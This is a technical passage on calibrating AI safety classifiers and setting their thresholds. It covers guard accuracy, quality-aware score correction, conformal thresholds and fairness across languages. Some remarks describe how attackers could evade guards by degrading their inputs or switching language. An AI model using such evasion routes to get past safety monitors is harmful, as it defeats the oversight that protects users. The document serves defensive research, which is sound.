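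To produce training data, the team ran each guard on 13 public datasets of attacks and benign prompts and recorded whether each verdict was right. They trained or prompted each correctness model using 12 of the datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until they had tested on every dataset. The table shows average results for two of the correctness models, GPT-5.4 prompted with ten examples and the smaller Phi-4, which the team fine-tuned.

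| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy | Phi-4's accuracy | Phi-4's ECE | Phi-4's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 0.230 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 76% | 76% | 0.216 | 0.732 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 82% | 76% | 0.206 | 0.781 |

The AUROC here is the probability that a right decision gets a higher correctness score than a wrong one. The lowest ECE of any correctness model was 0.206, which means that the predicted chance of a right decision was off by about 21 percentage points on average. An operator therefore could not assume that decisions with a correctness score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

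The ranking was more useful. With the best models, 37.5% to 52% of each guard's decisions could be kept at an error rate of 15% by selecting those with the highest scores, compared with error rates of 33% to 44% when every decision was kept.

A guard has only two possible verdicts, so predicting whether its verdict is right amounts to classifying the input again. If GPT-5.4 predicts that Granite Guardian was wrong to pass a prompt, it is classifying that prompt as harmful. Its 84% accuracy is therefore the accuracy of a second safety classifier, and an operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every input might do better using it as the guard. A cheaper correctness model makes more sense for choosing which inputs need a second check.

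The ranking results also do not show how much the correctness models learned about the inputs. Every prompt in HarmBench, one of the 13 datasets, is harmful, so a guard's decision is correct only when it flags the prompt. A correctness model could rank those decisions perfectly from the verdict alone. The guards missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs on average but flagged only 6% to 10% of benign ones, so giving "safe" verdicts lower scores would also have helped on many other datasets.

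Faulkner and colleagues chose datasets that vary in the type of attack but not in the quality of the input, so their results do not show whether a correctness model would detect a bad transcript or scan. A low score could also come from a new kind of attack or an unclear policy, so the operator could not tell from the score what to fix.

### Testing a quality measure

Researchers who study classifiers that can decline to decide already use a test much like the biometric discard test. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines coverage as the share of inputs on which a classifier gives a decision, and selective risk as the error rate on that share. Faulkner and colleagues plotted these two measures against each other, but their error rate combines false positives with misses. The steps below give the version sketched earlier, which keeps false positives and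 misses separate. This version is proposed by analogy with biometrics and is not an established procedure for safety classifiers.

1. Collect labelled benign and harmful inputs of varied quality, and fix the classifier's threshold.
2. Compute the quality measure for every input without using its label.
3. Rank the inputs by the measure and set aside the worst 1%, then 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.
4. At each step, plot the FPR on the remaining benign inputs and the FNR on the remaining harmful ones. Record how many inputs of each class were set aside.
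5. Compare both curves with the result of removing the same number of inputs from each class at random.

An invented example shows why the two curves should be separate.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors before | 100 (1%) | 250 (25%) |
| Inputs set aside | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors among those set aside | 40 | 30 |
| Errors among the rest | 60 (0.67%) | 220 (24.4%) |

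Removing inputs at random would have eliminated about 10 false positives and 25 misses. The measure clearly predicts false positives, but its slight success at predicting misses could easily be due to chance. Reporting only the combined error rate, which falls from 3.2% to 2.8%, would hide this difference. In a real test, the measure might also set aside a much larger share of harmful inputs than of benign ones, because some attackers write in unusual ways. The harmful inputs it sets aside count as neither detected nor missed until the operator decides what to do with them.

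### When discarding removes a group

A quality measure can also appear to work because it removes one group of users. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier decline uncertain cases generally raises its average accuracy but can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Declining cases worked better with models that were already equally accurate for every group.

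Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 benign inputs are in standard English, with an FPR of 0.5%, and 1,000 are in another dialect, with an FPR of 5.5%. The overall FPR is 1%. If the quality measure is perplexity and it ranks every dialect input below every standard one, setting aside the worst 10% halves the FPR to 0.5%. The curve looks excellent, but only because the operator has set aside every input in the dialect.

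To check for this, the operator can report the share of each group that the measure sets aside and plot both error curves within each group. The operator can also remove inputs at random, taking as many from each group as the measure did, and compare the results. In the example, setting aside the worst 5% removes 500 dialect texts, and choosing those 500 at random would lower the overall FPR to about 0.76%. If the measure does no better than that, it separates dialect texts from the rest but doesn't identify which of them the classifier will get wrong.

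These checks require test inputs with known dialects. Pairs of texts with the same meaning in different dialects, like those in Yang's dialect study, are especially useful. If the measure differs between the two versions but the classifier's error rates do not, the measure penalises the dialect for no reason. If the error rates differ too, the measure has found a real weakness in the classifier, but asking for a better copy of the input would not help, because the message arrived exactly as the writer wrote it.

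## Putting quality into the score

A clean request and a garbled one can get the same score from a safety classifier, but for the garbled one that score may be much weaker evidence of harm. An operator with a quality measure can allow for this by combining the score *s* and the quality measure *q* into one number, and then setting the threshold on that number. In theory, the best choice is the log-likelihood ratio:

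log *p*(*s* | *q*, harmful) − log *p*(*s* | *q*, benign)

The log-likelihood ratio (using the natural log) compares how common a score is among harmful and benign inputs of the same quality. A value of 0 means the score is equally likely in both classes, so it is not evidence either way. A value of 2.3 means the score is about ten times as likely for a harmful input as for a benign one.

In the earlier example of clean and degraded inputs, every score distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The log density for mean *m* is −(*s* − *m*)²/2 plus a constant. Clean inputs have means of 3 and 0, so their log-likelihood ratio is *s*²/2 − (*s* − 3)²/2, which simplifies to 3*s* − 4.5. Degraded inputs have means of 2.2 and 0.8, so theirs is 1.4*s* − 2.1.

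| Score | Ratio if clean | Ratio if degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.33 (2.326 before rounding) | 2.48 | 1.16 |
| 3.27 | 5.31 | 2.48 |

A score at the old threshold of 2.33 is 12 times as likely for a harmful input as for a benign one when the inputs are clean, but only 3.2 times as likely when they are degraded. Degradation also makes a low score weaker evidence that an input is benign.

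### Why quality helps even if it does not predict harm

If the same share of harmful and benign inputs is degraded, knowing only that an input is degraded gives no information about whether it is harmful, but it does change how informative the score is. For a quality measure to help in this case, it and the score must be statistically dependent, according to Kryszczuk's *Classification with Class-Independent Quality Information for Biometric Verification*. The lighting measure described earlier fails this condition for the face recogniser that is insensitive to lighting. *Improving biometric verification with class-independent quality information* calls measures that meet the condition "conditionally relevant classification features".

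Kryszczuk and Andrzej Drygajlo turned the idea into a method called Q-stack, which trains a second classifier on the first one's score and the quality measures. On synthetic data, a threshold on the score alone had an error rate of 13%, and two versions of the second classifier reduced it to 5% and 3%. The table shows the best results on real samples, measured as the average of the two error rates.

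| Samples | Score alone | With quality |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 27% | 21.2% |
| Fingerprints | 0.86% | 0.39% |

The quality measure for faces was just an image's correlation with an average face, and the recogniser was already weak. The fingerprint test used NIST's own matcher and quality tool. In a third test, of faces and fingerprints combined, one version reduced the average error from 0.76% to 0.26%. Nearly all of that came from one error rate, which fell from 1.18% to 0.22%, while the other fell only from 0.33% to 0.29%. An operator who cared mainly about the second error rate would have gained very little.

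### What each term can correct

An operator rarely knows the score distributions at every level of quality. Logistic regression avoids the problem by estimating the ratio directly from labelled examples, in the form

*w*₀ + *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*q* + *w*₃*sq*

Let *q* be 0 for clean inputs and 1 for degraded ones. The weights *w*₀ = −4.5, *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = 2.4 and *w*₃ = −1.6 then reproduce both formulas in the example. *w*₀ and *w*₁ convert clean scores into ratios, *w*₂ adds or subtracts a fixed amount as quality changes, and *w*₃ changes how much each point of score counts. The right values for *w*₂ and *w*₃ depend on how degradation affects the scores.

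| Effect of degradation | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.8 | −2.4 | 0 |
| All shrink towards 1.5, including the spread | −5.14 | 3.43 |
| Class means move closer, spread unchanged | 2.4 | −1.6 |

*w*₃ is positive when all the scores shrink together, because each point of score has to count for more, and negative when the classes overlap more, because each point is weaker evidence. The correction, like a separate threshold for degraded inputs, restores the original performance in the top two rows but not in the last, where the AUROC among degraded inputs stays at 0.84.

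Many systems leave out *w*₃. This does no harm with two quality bands and one threshold, because a *w*₂ of −2.83 alone gives the same cutoff of 3.27 for degraded inputs. But if the operator later lowered the threshold on the ratio to 0, the simpler formula would flag degraded inputs only above 2.44, instead of the correct 1.5. The missing term therefore matters to an operator who adjusts the threshold often or runs a cascade with two thresholds.

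Logistic regression normally estimates the odds of harm for the mix of inputs in its training set. Giving the harmful and benign examples equal total weight makes it estimate the likelihood ratio instead. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues recommend this weighting when the true prevalence is unknown.

The regression will also pick up any link between quality and harm in the training data. Suppose 40% of the harmful examples are degraded but only 10% of the benign ones. Degradation is then evidence of harm, and the regression adds log 4, or 1.39, to the ratio of every degraded input. The score needed to flag a degraded input falls from 3.27 to 2.28, which raises the FPR on degraded inputs to 6.9% and detection to 47%. This adjustment is correct on average as long as attackers keep writing this way, but people with bad microphones or unusual spelling get more false alarms. An operator can avoid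 this by weighting the examples so that both classes have the same mix of quality.

### Quality-aware scoring in biometrics

Biometric researchers have combined quality with scores since at least 2003. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) describes several approaches. One system combined two fingerprint recognisers and, as image quality fell, gave more weight to the one that worked better on poor prints. In 2006 Nandakumar and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio based on the joint distribution of score and quality, so it also uses any evidence from quality itself.

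Norman Poh, Josef Kittler and colleagues worked on quality-based score normalisation, which converts scores from different devices or conditions to a common scale. In the version that Singh and colleagues describe, the device that took a sample is unknown, so the system estimates the probability of each device from the quality measures. It then averages the devices' score distributions, weighted by those probabilities, before computing the ratio.

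The same calculation works for quality bands when the quality measure is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an input scoring 2.33 is degraded. That score is 12 times as likely for a harmful input as for a benign one if the input is clean, and 3.2 times as likely if it is degraded. The combined figure is 4.7, well below the midpoint of 7.6, because benign inputs reach 2.33 much more often when they are degraded.

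Kittler, Poh and colleagues observe that using quality in this way has the same effect as varying the threshold with quality. They also ask whether quality should be a feature, which the classifier weighs along with the score, or a measure of confidence in the score. The logistic formula allows both, since *w*₂ is the weight on quality as a feature and *w*₃ adjusts how much the system relies on the score as quality changes.

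Speaker recognition provides some of the clearest results. A few seconds of speech contain less information about a voice than a minute does, so scores depend on the length of the recording. Mandasari, Saeidi and colleagues proposed adding a function of duration to the formula that converts scores into likelihood ratios (*Quality Measure Functions for Calibration of Speaker Recognition Systems*, 2013).

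Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020), in *The IDLAB VoxSRC-20 Submission*, applied the idea to a neural network, using the logistic formula without *w*₃. They fitted it on 30,000 pairs of recordings, with equal numbers of short-short, long-long and short-long pairs. Adding the duration of speech lowered the equal error rate by an average of 6% across four test sets. They then added a measure of how closely a voice resembled the most similar speakers in the training data, which can reveal noise or an unfamiliar kind of voice. Together, the two measures lowered the equal error rate by an average of 11%, and on one set it fell from 0.68% to 0.56%. Adding more quality measures didn't lower it further.

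The gain was much smaller at a strict threshold. The two quality measures together reduced weighted error by only 3% when one point of false acceptances counted as much as 99 points of false rejections. Safety classifiers that aim for an FPR of 0.1% also use strict thresholds, so the 3% figure is probably the better guide to what their operators could expect.

The system in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) still uses this method, combining the score with the duration, signal-to-noise ratio and embedding magnitude of each of the two recordings.

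A correction that works with exact quality values may do worse in operation, where the system has to estimate them. *Robustness of Quality-based Score Calibration of Speaker Recognition Systems* (Nautsch, Saeidi and colleagues, 2016) compares measured and estimated quality in noisy and short recordings. *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* (Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues) describes a method that handles unpredictable conditions by choosing calibration data separately for each comparison, with the option of declining to give a score. A safety team could similarly calibrate on labelled examples that match an input's length, language and source, if it had enough of them.

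### One threshold on the ratio

Once scores are log-likelihood ratios, the best threshold depends only on the prevalence and the costs of the two errors. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues note that an operator who replaces part of the system therefore does not need a new threshold, although the new part's scores still need converting. With *M* as the harm from a missed attack, *A* as the harm from a false alarm and π as the prevalence, flagging an input lowers the expected cost if

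log-likelihood ratio > log(*A*(1 − π) / (*M*π))

The clean threshold of 2.33 corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 2.48. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this threshold is optimal when a missed attack is about 840 times as bad as a false alarm. Degraded inputs reach the same ratio only at a score of 3.27, where the false positive rate is 0.7% and the detection rate is 14%.

The detection rate is this low because of how the operator weighs missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose 10% of a million requests are degraded, including ten of the 100 harmful ones. Raising the threshold for degraded inputs from 2.33 to 3.27 prevents more than 5,600 false alarms but lets through about three more attacks. That is over 1,800 false alarms avoided for each extra miss, which is worthwhile for an operator who considers a missed attack 840 times as bad as a false alarm.

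The next table compares a threshold on the score with a threshold on the ratio. Both give an overall FPR of 1%, and harmful inputs are degraded as often as benign ones.

| Share degraded | Overall detection, score | Overall detection, ratio | Detection on degraded inputs, score | Detection on degraded inputs, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 69% | 38% | 15% |
| 40% | 45% | 52% | 27% | 16% |

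The ratio catches more attacks overall because it allows false alarms mostly on clean inputs, where the same number of false alarms yields more detections. However, it misses about 85% of degraded attacks. The score needed to flag an input rises as quality falls further. If the two class means were only 0.2 apart, the required score would be about 14, so practically nothing would be flagged.

Minimising average loss is reasonable when the mix of inputs is stable and a missed attack does the same harm whatever form it takes. It is a poor objective if attackers can lower the quality of their own requests, or if the operator has promised a minimum detection rate for every kind of input.

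### How well calibrated guard models are

A guard model's score can be converted to a log-likelihood ratio if the model's probabilities are accurate, but released guards often give inaccurate ones. *Safety Reconstructed* compares its own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others on seven datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for some of these guards. PHTest, the dataset in the last column, contains only harmless prompts, but many use alarming words, as in a question about killing a mosquito.

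| Guard | Average of seven datasets | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 11.8% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 12.0% | 26.9% | 23.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 38.5% | 27.3% | 65.4% |

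LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, but it was lowest on only one of the seven datasets. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 is also small compared with the differences between studies. For example, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with 20.6% here.

LLaDA-Guard computes a likelihood ratio from the text. It is a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. To judge a prompt, it hides about 15% of the tokens and measures how well it can restore them when the label is "unsafe" and when it is "safe". It does this for three random selections of tokens, and the score is the estimated difference in the text's log probability under the two labels. In principle, a typing error that is equally likely under both labels cancels out. In practice, this depends on how such errors were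 distributed in the training data, and *Safety Reconstructed* does not test misspelt text or transcripts.

LLaDA-Guard was tested on diluted prompts, made by adding neutral filler and moving the harmful part to different positions. Its F1 stayed close to its best value, while several ordinary guards did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt. The model ranked inputs less well when it predicted the label directly than when it used the reconstruction method, although its training favoured reconstruction. That comparison does not include expected calibration error (ECE), so it is unclear how much the likelihood ratio contributes to the better calibration.

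*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a different probability, the chance that an answer will turn out unsafe given how it begins. Its inputs are the prompt and the main model's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first few steps. To create training targets, the team had the main model finish each answer 16 times from the same point, and a separate judge model classified the results. If the judge classified four of the 16 as unsafe, the target was 0.25.

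After ten tokens, ProbGuard's average ECE across three main models and three datasets was 0.037, compared with 0.131 for the best alternative, Qwen3Guard's streaming model. These figures are not comparable with LLaDA-Guard's, because they measure agreement with the judge's estimates, not with labels. ProbGuard also had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of target that the test used. The judge also makes errors; on one dataset, it flagged 5.8% of safe answers, so a prompt that always leads to safe answers could have an average target of about 0.058 instead of 0.

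Neither LLaDA-Guard nor ProbGuard takes input quality as a variable, and no released guard model appears to do so. A classifier that ignores quality can have a low ECE on mixed inputs and still be miscalibrated within each quality band. In the two-band example, suppose 10% of inputs are degraded and the test set has equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs. A classifier that ignores quality but is perfectly calibrated on this mix would map a score of 2.33 to a 90% probability of harm. The true probability is 92% for clean inputs and 76% for degraded ones. These errors cancel in the average, so an operator has to measure calibration in each band to find them.

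### Correcting the score or retraining the classifier

The alternative is to train the classifier on degraded examples so that it classifies them more accurately. This can improve the ranking of inputs within a quality band, which a correction based on the score and quality measure cannot do. In the example, if training recovered half of the separation lost to degradation, detection on degraded inputs at a 1% false positive rate would rise from 18% to 45%. Noise training recovered about half of the lost accuracy for Laya in Portuguese.

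Training cannot recover information that the input no longer contains, such as a "never" that a speech recogniser has turned into "ever". It also requires access to the classifier's weights and, as the fake-news experiment showed, can reduce accuracy on ordinary text. The logistic correction has only four weights for one quality measure, and an operator can fit it to a vendor's classifier if the vendor returns a score. However, it needs labelled harmful examples at each level of quality and a quality measure that works in operation.

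The two methods can be combined. Thienpondt and colleagues trained their network on recordings with added noise, echo, compression and changes of tempo, and the quality correction still lowered its error rates. Part of that gain came from correcting for duration, which the added noise was not meant to address, so the result does not show how much a correction for noise adds after training with noise. The operator should retrain the classifier before fitting the correction, because retraining changes the score distributions.

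## Separate thresholds for separate contexts

An operator can give each context, such as a language, a length range or a quality band, its own threshold instead of correcting the score for quality. The operator sorts the benign calibration inputs by context and sets each threshold at a quantile of that context's scores.

A shared threshold can fail when benign scores differ between groups. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested watermark detectors, which look for hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as AI-generated. They set one threshold using unwatermarked text pooled from 11 languages. For one combination of watermark and language model, the detector then found no watermarked text in any language, although its average AUROC was 0.986. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised the average detection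 rate to 80%.

One language alone could cause such a failure. In a pool of 11 equally common languages, each accounts for about 9% of the texts. If an eighth of one language's benign texts get the maximum score, they fill the top 1% of the pool, and a 1% target pushes the shared threshold to the maximum. But separate thresholds help little when the classes overlap. In a harder test with another watermark, they raised average detection only from 39% to 41%.

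### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that give statistical guarantees without assuming any particular shape for the score distribution. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the operator sorts *n* benign scores from lowest to highest and uses the one with rank

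⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The classifier flags anything that scores higher. With 500 benign examples and a 1% target, the threshold is the 496th score from the bottom. A new benign input from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions among the existing scores, and five of those positions are above the threshold. Its chance of being a false positive is therefore 5/501, just under 1%.

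The guarantee caps the probability of flagging a new benign input at α. It holds for any classifier, even one that returns random numbers, so it doesn't ensure that harmful inputs are detected. It assumes that the calibration inputs and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a new speech recogniser would break that assumption. Weighted versions relax it but require an estimate of how the traffic has changed.

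The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 benign examples and a 1% target, the true FPR has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 examples, it has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

Angelopoulos and Bates applied the method to detecting toxic comments in several languages. At a 10% FPR, the classifier caught 70% of the toxic comments. That FPR is for all the languages combined, so the rate in any one language could be much higher. Repeating the calculation within each language gives each its own guarantee. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for groups that do not overlap, including groups defined partly by the correct label, such as benign inputs in Welsh.

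### How many benign examples each context needs

With fewer than 99 benign examples, the rank for a 1% target is higher than *n*, so no finite threshold qualifies and the classifier cannot flag anything. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 benign examples.

An operator who wants 95% confidence in the threshold actually chosen needs more. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the minimum as

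*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where δ is the accepted risk of missing the target, here 5%. This gives 299 examples for a 1% FPR and 2,995 for 0.1%. The same numbers apply to checking a fixed threshold. If its true FPR were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 299 benign inputs would be just under 5%.

With 50 languages and four quality bands, there are 200 contexts.

| Requirement | Each context, 1% FPR | All 200, 1% FPR | Each context, 0.1% FPR | All 200, 0.1% FPR |
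|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite conformal threshold | 99 | 19,800 | 999 | 199,800 |
| 95% confidence in each context separately | 299 | 59,800 | 2,995 | 599,000 |
| 95% confidence in all contexts at once | 826 | 165,200 | 8,290 | 1,658,000 |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that separate guarantees for each context do not guarantee that all contexts meet their targets together, which is why the last row is included. If each of 200 contexts has a 5% risk of missing its target, about ten may miss it. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of contexts, which here gives 0.025% for each.

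All these figures are minimums, and meeting them exactly puts the threshold at the highest benign score, which hurts detection. With 1,000 benign examples and a 1% target, the rule from Tong and colleagues allows four scores above the threshold instead of ten. For the clean inputs in the earlier bell-curve example, that would lower detection from 75% to about 66%. With 10,000 examples, the rule allows 83 instead of 100, so detection falls much less. In a simulation with about 500 benign examples per dataset, Tong and colleagues chose thresholds that met a 5% target on the data without this margin, and only about half of them had a true FPR below 5%.

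Benign examples are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but one harmful input among them could raise the threshold a lot. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 2,995 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers should therefore check the highest-scoring inputs in each context before the operator sets that context's threshold.

Small groups are also hard to audit. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a moderation system whose FPR was 16.7% for content in an unknown language and 8.7% for English. The first figure comes from two errors in 12 safe items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.7% to 44.8%. With so few items, the comparison would reliably detect a difference only if the true FPR in the unknown-language group were about 45% or more.

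### Sharing data between small groups

The simplest remedy is to merge groups until each has enough examples. An operator could arrange languages in a hierarchy and, when one has too little data, use the threshold for its family. The guarantee then covers only the merged group, so two equally common languages with FPRs of 0.2% and 1.8% would together meet a 1% target even though the second exceeds it. Merging is safer when the languages have similar scores on benign inputs, and when that similarity is judged on data not used to set the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues found that differences in watermark detection mostly followed language families, which supports merging by family, but only two of their eight families included more than one language.

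Another option is shrinkage, which pulls a small group's threshold towards the overall one:

threshold = *w* × own threshold + (1 − *w*) × overall threshold

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, with *w* near 1 for large groups and near 0 for small ones. One such formula is *w* = *n*/(*n* + λ), where the operator chooses λ. Suppose λ is 200, the overall threshold is 2.33, and a rare language with the degraded scores from the earlier example needs a threshold of 3.13. With 1,000 examples, its threshold would be about 3.0 and its FPR 1.4%. With 50 examples, its threshold would be 2.49 and its FPR 4.6%, not much better than the 6.3% with no adjustment. Shrinkage makes thresholds more stable, but it removes the guarantee and helps least for small groups that differ most from the rest. With fewer than 99 examples and a 1% target, the conformal threshold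 is infinite, so the operator has to shrink an ordinary estimate of the threshold instead.

Groups can also overlap. For example, a long transcript in Welsh belongs to a language, a length range and a quality band. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. With 50 languages and four quality bands, the operator then needs enough data for each of 54 groups instead of each of 200 combinations.

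An overall ECE can hide poor calibration on one type of input. Brom and Li report that on Portuguese commands, one version of the Laya model had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on commands about dates and times. Small samples inflate the ECE, but probably not by that much.

Multicalibration concerns probabilities, so it needs harmful examples and does not hold the FPR at a target. An operator with an FPR target could use quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the benign scores from input features. If the regression adds one adjustment for language and another for quality band, it can hold the FPR near 1% for Welsh as a whole and for transcripts as a whole, but Welsh transcripts could still have an FPR of 3%.

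### Point estimates and certified thresholds

Brom and Li measured how often a threshold that looks good on the calibration set misses its target on the wider population. Their target was the accuracy of a decision model's automatic decisions, not an FPR, but the statistical problem is similar. They compared three main rules:

- The point estimate starts at the lowest threshold and moves up until the automatic decisions in the calibration set reach the target accuracy.
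- Learn then Test, from a 2021 paper of that name, starts at the highest threshold and moves down. At each step it tests whether the results could plausibly come from a model below the target accuracy, and it stops at the first threshold that fails the test.
- The Beta-bound rule begins by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the calibration results. A threshold qualifies if there is now at least a 95% probability that its accuracy meets the target, and the rule picks the lowest one that qualifies.

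Suppose the target accuracy is 95%, and at some threshold the model decides 200 calibration commands automatically and gets nine wrong. The point estimate is 95.5%, so a rule that uses it alone accepts the threshold. Learn then Test rejects the threshold, because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would do at least this well 45% of the time. Learn then Test and the Beta-bound rule would both accept the threshold only if the model made at most four errors, an accuracy of at least 98%.

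The team ran 190 evaluations across models, languages and subject areas. In each, they drew thousands of calibration sets from a fixed collection of items and checked the resulting thresholds on the whole collection. A rule failed an evaluation if clearly more than 5% of its thresholds missed the target. The point estimate failed in 147 evaluations, the Beta-bound rule in one, and Learn then Test in none. Another six evaluations were inconclusive for the Beta-bound rule.

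| Model | Thresholds that missed: point / Beta / Learn then Test | Automatic decisions per 1,000: point / Beta / Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 29.0% / 1.5% / 1.2% | 659 / 494 / 478 |
| Original Laya | 47.7% / 2.7% / 1.0% | 277 / 162 / 89 |
| Fine-tuned Laya | 32.1% / 2.4% / 1.7% | 737 / 686 / 652 |

Learn then Test reduced automatic decisions most for the weakest model, the original Laya, which lost about two thirds of them. The fine-tuned version lost only 12%. The Beta-bound rule kept more decisions automatic mainly because it can skip a threshold that fails and accept a lower one. That gives it more chances to accept a threshold by luck, so it lacks Learn then Test's guarantee.

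Both cautious rules fail when the data is divided too finely. Brom and Li set a separate threshold for each of 59 intents, with about 17 calibration examples per intent. At a 99% target, the point estimate missed the target in 34% to 85% of random splits, and the Beta-bound rule allowed no automatic decisions.

Setting one threshold per language is more practical, but each threshold still needs hundreds of labels. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, 2026) tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity in 51 languages. When they fitted a threshold in each language for a 5% error rate, the average error on new items was 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half of the thresholds produced error rates above 5%. With 150 labels per language, Learn then Test found an acceptable threshold for Microsoft's model in 30% of trials. With 500 labels, it found one in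 87% of trials for Microsoft's model but only 18% for OpenAI's.

### When new items differ slightly

Brom and Li also checked thresholds on about 3,000 new commands in each of two languages, drawn from the same dataset's development portion or from test commands they had not sampled. The cautious rules still worked in four of six cases, but even Learn then Test failed in the other two.

In one of the failures, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original sample to 96.5% on the new commands. A 99% guarantee then failed for 30% of the thresholds from Learn then Test and 41% of those from the Beta-bound rule. In the other failure, the English version of Laya was slightly more accurate on the new commands, but its confidence scores ranked them differently. A 95% guarantee failed for 6.1% of the Learn then Test thresholds and 10.9% of the Beta-bound thresholds. An operator therefore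 has to keep checking a certified threshold on current traffic, even if the source of the inputs seems unchanged.

### Equal false positive rates or equal detection

An operator who sets separate thresholds must also decide what should be equal across contexts. The table uses the clean and degraded score distributions from the earlier example. Degraded inputs make up 10% of each class, and the overall FPR is 1% in every row.

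| Rule | FPR, clean | FPR, degraded | Detection, clean | Detection, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.6% | 4.4% | 69% | 38% |
| Equal FPR | 1% | 1% | 75% | 18% |
| Equal detection | 0.15% | 8.6% | 51% | 51% |

With one threshold, users whose inputs are degraded receive 44% of the false alarms, though they send only 10% of the benign traffic. Setting separate thresholds that give degraded and clean inputs the same false positive rate cuts their share to 10%, while setting them to give the same detection rate raises it to 86%. The equal-FPR thresholds also catch the most attacks overall, 69%, as long as attackers use degraded inputs no more often than other people. If every attacker switches to degraded inputs, those thresholds catch 18% of attacks, and the equal-detection thresholds catch the most, 51%.

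The case for equal false positive rates (FPRs) is that a harmless user's chance of being refused should not depend on their language or microphone. Changing a shared threshold does not achieve this. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher FPR for African American English than for standard American English at almost every threshold. Equal FPRs are also easier to certify, because certifying them requires only benign examples.

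The case for equal detection is strongest when attackers can choose the context. A person seeking weapons instructions can try several languages, so the system is only as safe as the language with the lowest detection rate. Harassment victims often speak the same language as the harasser, so low detection in a language leaves its speakers less protected. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that speakers of under-represented languages face both over-flagging and missed harm, and that developers who try to fix one problem should measure the effect on the other.

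Setting the same FPR target for every language can leave detection unequal. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that compares each prompt with 13,811 known English attacks. They set a threshold in each language for an FPR of at most 1%. On one benchmark, the detector caught 91.9% of English attacks but 78.5% to 87.7% of attacks translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On a more varied benchmark, detection was nearly equal across languages but too low to be useful, at 3% to 6%, so an operator also needs a minimum detection rate.

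Certifying a minimum detection rate requires harmful examples from each context. By the same formula as before, if the classifier catches every example, each context needs 29 to show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses at most 10% of attacks, so 200 contexts need 5,800. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a limit on false positives with equal opportunity, a fairness standard usually defined as equal detection rates across groups. The last row of the table shows a compromise of this kind, which lowers detection on clean inputs from 75% to 51%.

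A single threshold has advantages too. It needs no language identifier, which can fail on short messages, and attackers can't get a higher threshold by making an input look as if it came from another context. It also treats inputs with the same score the same way. But the same score may be stronger evidence in one context than in another, and a pooled threshold can fail badly, as it did with the watermark detector that caught nothing.

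For severe misuse, a minimum detection rate in every context seems a better priority than equal false positive rates, since attackers will look for the context where detection is weakest. Equal false positive rates make more sense where a miss does little harm and attackers have little reason to change how they write.

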